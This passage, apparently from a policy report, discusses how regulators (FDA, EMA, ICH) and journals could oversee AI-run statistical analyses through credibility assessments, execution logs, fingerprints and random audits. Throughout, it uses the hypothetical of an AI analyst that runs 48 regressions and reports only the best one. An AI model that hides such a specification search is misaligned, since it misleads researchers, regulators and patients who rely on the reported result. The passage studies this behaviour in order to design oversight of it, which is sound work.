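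The draft covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, and it also excludes office work, such as drafting a submission, if that work does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. An AI analyst that chose the regression for a trial's main result seems to fall within its scope. It is less clear whether the draft covers a coding assistant that only writes the code for a regression already specified in the analysis plan. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

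A sponsor would work through seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the AI model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible in that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any deviations.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

These steps resemble an analysis plan, but they concern the credibility of the model. Even if a sponsor showed that its AI analyst nearly always writes correct regressions, the analyst could still run 48 correct regressions and report only the best one. To address this selective reporting, the sponsor would have to define the model's role narrowly, for example as running the planned specification once, and test whether the model stays within that role.

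The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. At the end of June 2026, it still described the guidance as a draft. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. Finding a later version of the guidance may require a different search term, because the FDA now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

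In Europe, EMA's committees for human and veterinary medicines adopted a paper on AI in September 2024, according to EMA's *Artificial intelligence*. *Harnessing AI in European Clinical Trials*, an Applied Clinical Trials article that may describe the draft rather than the adopted version, reports that a model used to transform or analyse trial data counts as part of the statistical analysis. The company would have to follow the usual statistical guidelines and examine how the model affects the final inference. On that reading, analyses produced by AI would still be subject to the analysis plan. More specific guidance on AI in clinical development is at an early stage, and EMA plans a public consultation on a concept paper.

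The two agencies also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, including a clear context of use and sound data governance. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary.

A company that relies on AI can still face consequences under existing rules. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), company representatives allegedly said they did not know about certain requirements because the AI had not flagged them. The case concerned manufacturing, but a sponsor that blamed its AI analyst for an undisclosed search across model specifications would be unlikely to receive more lenient treatment.

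### Journals and conferences

A replication package contains the data and code that an outsider needs to reproduce a paper's results. Some journals in economics and political science employ data editors, who check these packages before publication. A data editor who ran the city's package could find a missing file, a typing error or an invented coefficient. But the package would contain the second version of the script, which fits one model, and its result would match the report.

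Journals and ethics bodies already agree that an AI tool cannot be an author and that people remain accountable, as Kuznetsov and colleagues note. Under these rules, a paper could state that an AI analyst wrote the code without disclosing how many analyses the AI ran. A more useful disclosure form would require authors to report the number of sessions, the number of specifications tried and the location of the log.

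Researchers have proposed stronger rules, which differ in what they would cover:

| Proposal | What authors would provide | Would it cover the city's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Logs of the entire research process and the generated code, which journals and conferences would actively audit | Yes, if the AI analyst worked autonomously |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | The full provenance record in machine-readable form, with a report on the validation checks | Yes, because an agent ran the analysis |
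| Vaccaro | A preregistration that includes the history of pilot tests | No, because it concerns experiments in which AI agents are the subjects |

These are recommendations to journals and conferences and, in Vaccaro's case, also to funders. An author has to check the journal's current AI policy, because it can change after the paper is written and before it is submitted.

In 2025, workshops at a machine-learning conference and the main programme of a computational linguistics conference accepted papers that AI systems had produced with varying amounts of human help. Luo and colleagues wrote their proposal partly in response to such acceptances, which they worry encourage unscrupulous researchers to submit large numbers of AI-generated papers under their own names.

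The word "autonomously" would be hard to apply, because a researcher who approved each of the AI analyst's steps could claim the analysis was not autonomous, even though the search would be the same. None of the three proposals would cover someone who ran the 48 regressions by hand.

### Who stores the logs and who reads them

In a trial, the sponsor stores the records at its own expense, and inspectors can demand access. Under E6(R3), regulators should not routinely request the reports of a sponsor's own auditors, because this could compromise the auditors' independence, but they may request them if they suspect serious noncompliance. A journal usually has no inspectors and relies on volunteers to review papers.

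Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year with AI-run analyses and accepts 100. If a statistician needs a day to read each log, reading every log takes 1,000 working days, the work of at least four full-time staff. Reading only the logs of accepted papers takes 100 days, and reading a random fifth of those takes 20. An author who hid a specification search in five accepted papers would have about a two-thirds chance that at least one would be audited. The audit might miss the search, but the author could not know which logs the journal would pick.

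Confidentiality limits what authors can submit. A journal cannot publish a log that contains patient records, although an inspector can read those records at the sponsor's premises. The institution that holds the data could keep the log, give the journal a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and let one reader inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers who analyse a company's data may not have the right to offer even this. Other researchers may use a product that does not export its full record, or a model whose provider forbids them to record its reasoning.

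A journal has to decide what to do when authors cannot provide an execution log through no fault of their own. Rejecting every such paper would exclude much research on confidential data, but accepting any excuse would let authors avoid the rule by choosing software that keeps no log. Clinical trial rules match the response to the severity of the problem. A sponsor that discovers noncompliance likely to affect the reliability of its results should find the cause, correct it and, in serious cases, notify the regulator. A journal could similarly publish an analysis without a log if the paper states what is missing and presents the results as exploratory. A dated plan and an independent rerun could justify a stronger claim.

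### Light rules and strict rules

One argument for light rules is that strict ones would burden researchers with little staff or funding. A drug company can employ people to maintain audit trails, but a doctoral student would have to do this alone, and Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that data management is already hard to fund. A rule that applied only to AI-run analyses would also give authors a reason to conceal their use of AI, and readers cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete. Brodeur and colleagues warned that reluctant authors could comply with compulsory plans by filing empty ones. Even for trials, E6(R3) leaves room for judgement by tying the amount of checking to the risk.

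Voluntary disclosure, however, has a poor record. Most of the researchers in Ofosu and Posner's sample who tested unplanned hypotheses did not disclose this, even though they had a plan on file. Logs also need to be recorded while the analysis runs, which software can do automatically, because nobody can reliably reconstruct one if a reader becomes suspicious two years later.

This difference in timing favours a strict rule about keeping logs and a looser one about auditing them. A journal could require every author of an AI-run analysis to keep the log, and to deposit its fingerprint where the data allow, but audit only a random sample and any paper about which someone raises a specific doubt. It could also reserve the full requirements for confirmatory claims. ICH makes a similar distinction in E9, which requires the protocol of a confirmatory trial to set out the main features of the analysis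 but allows the protocol of an exploratory trial to describe only general principles.
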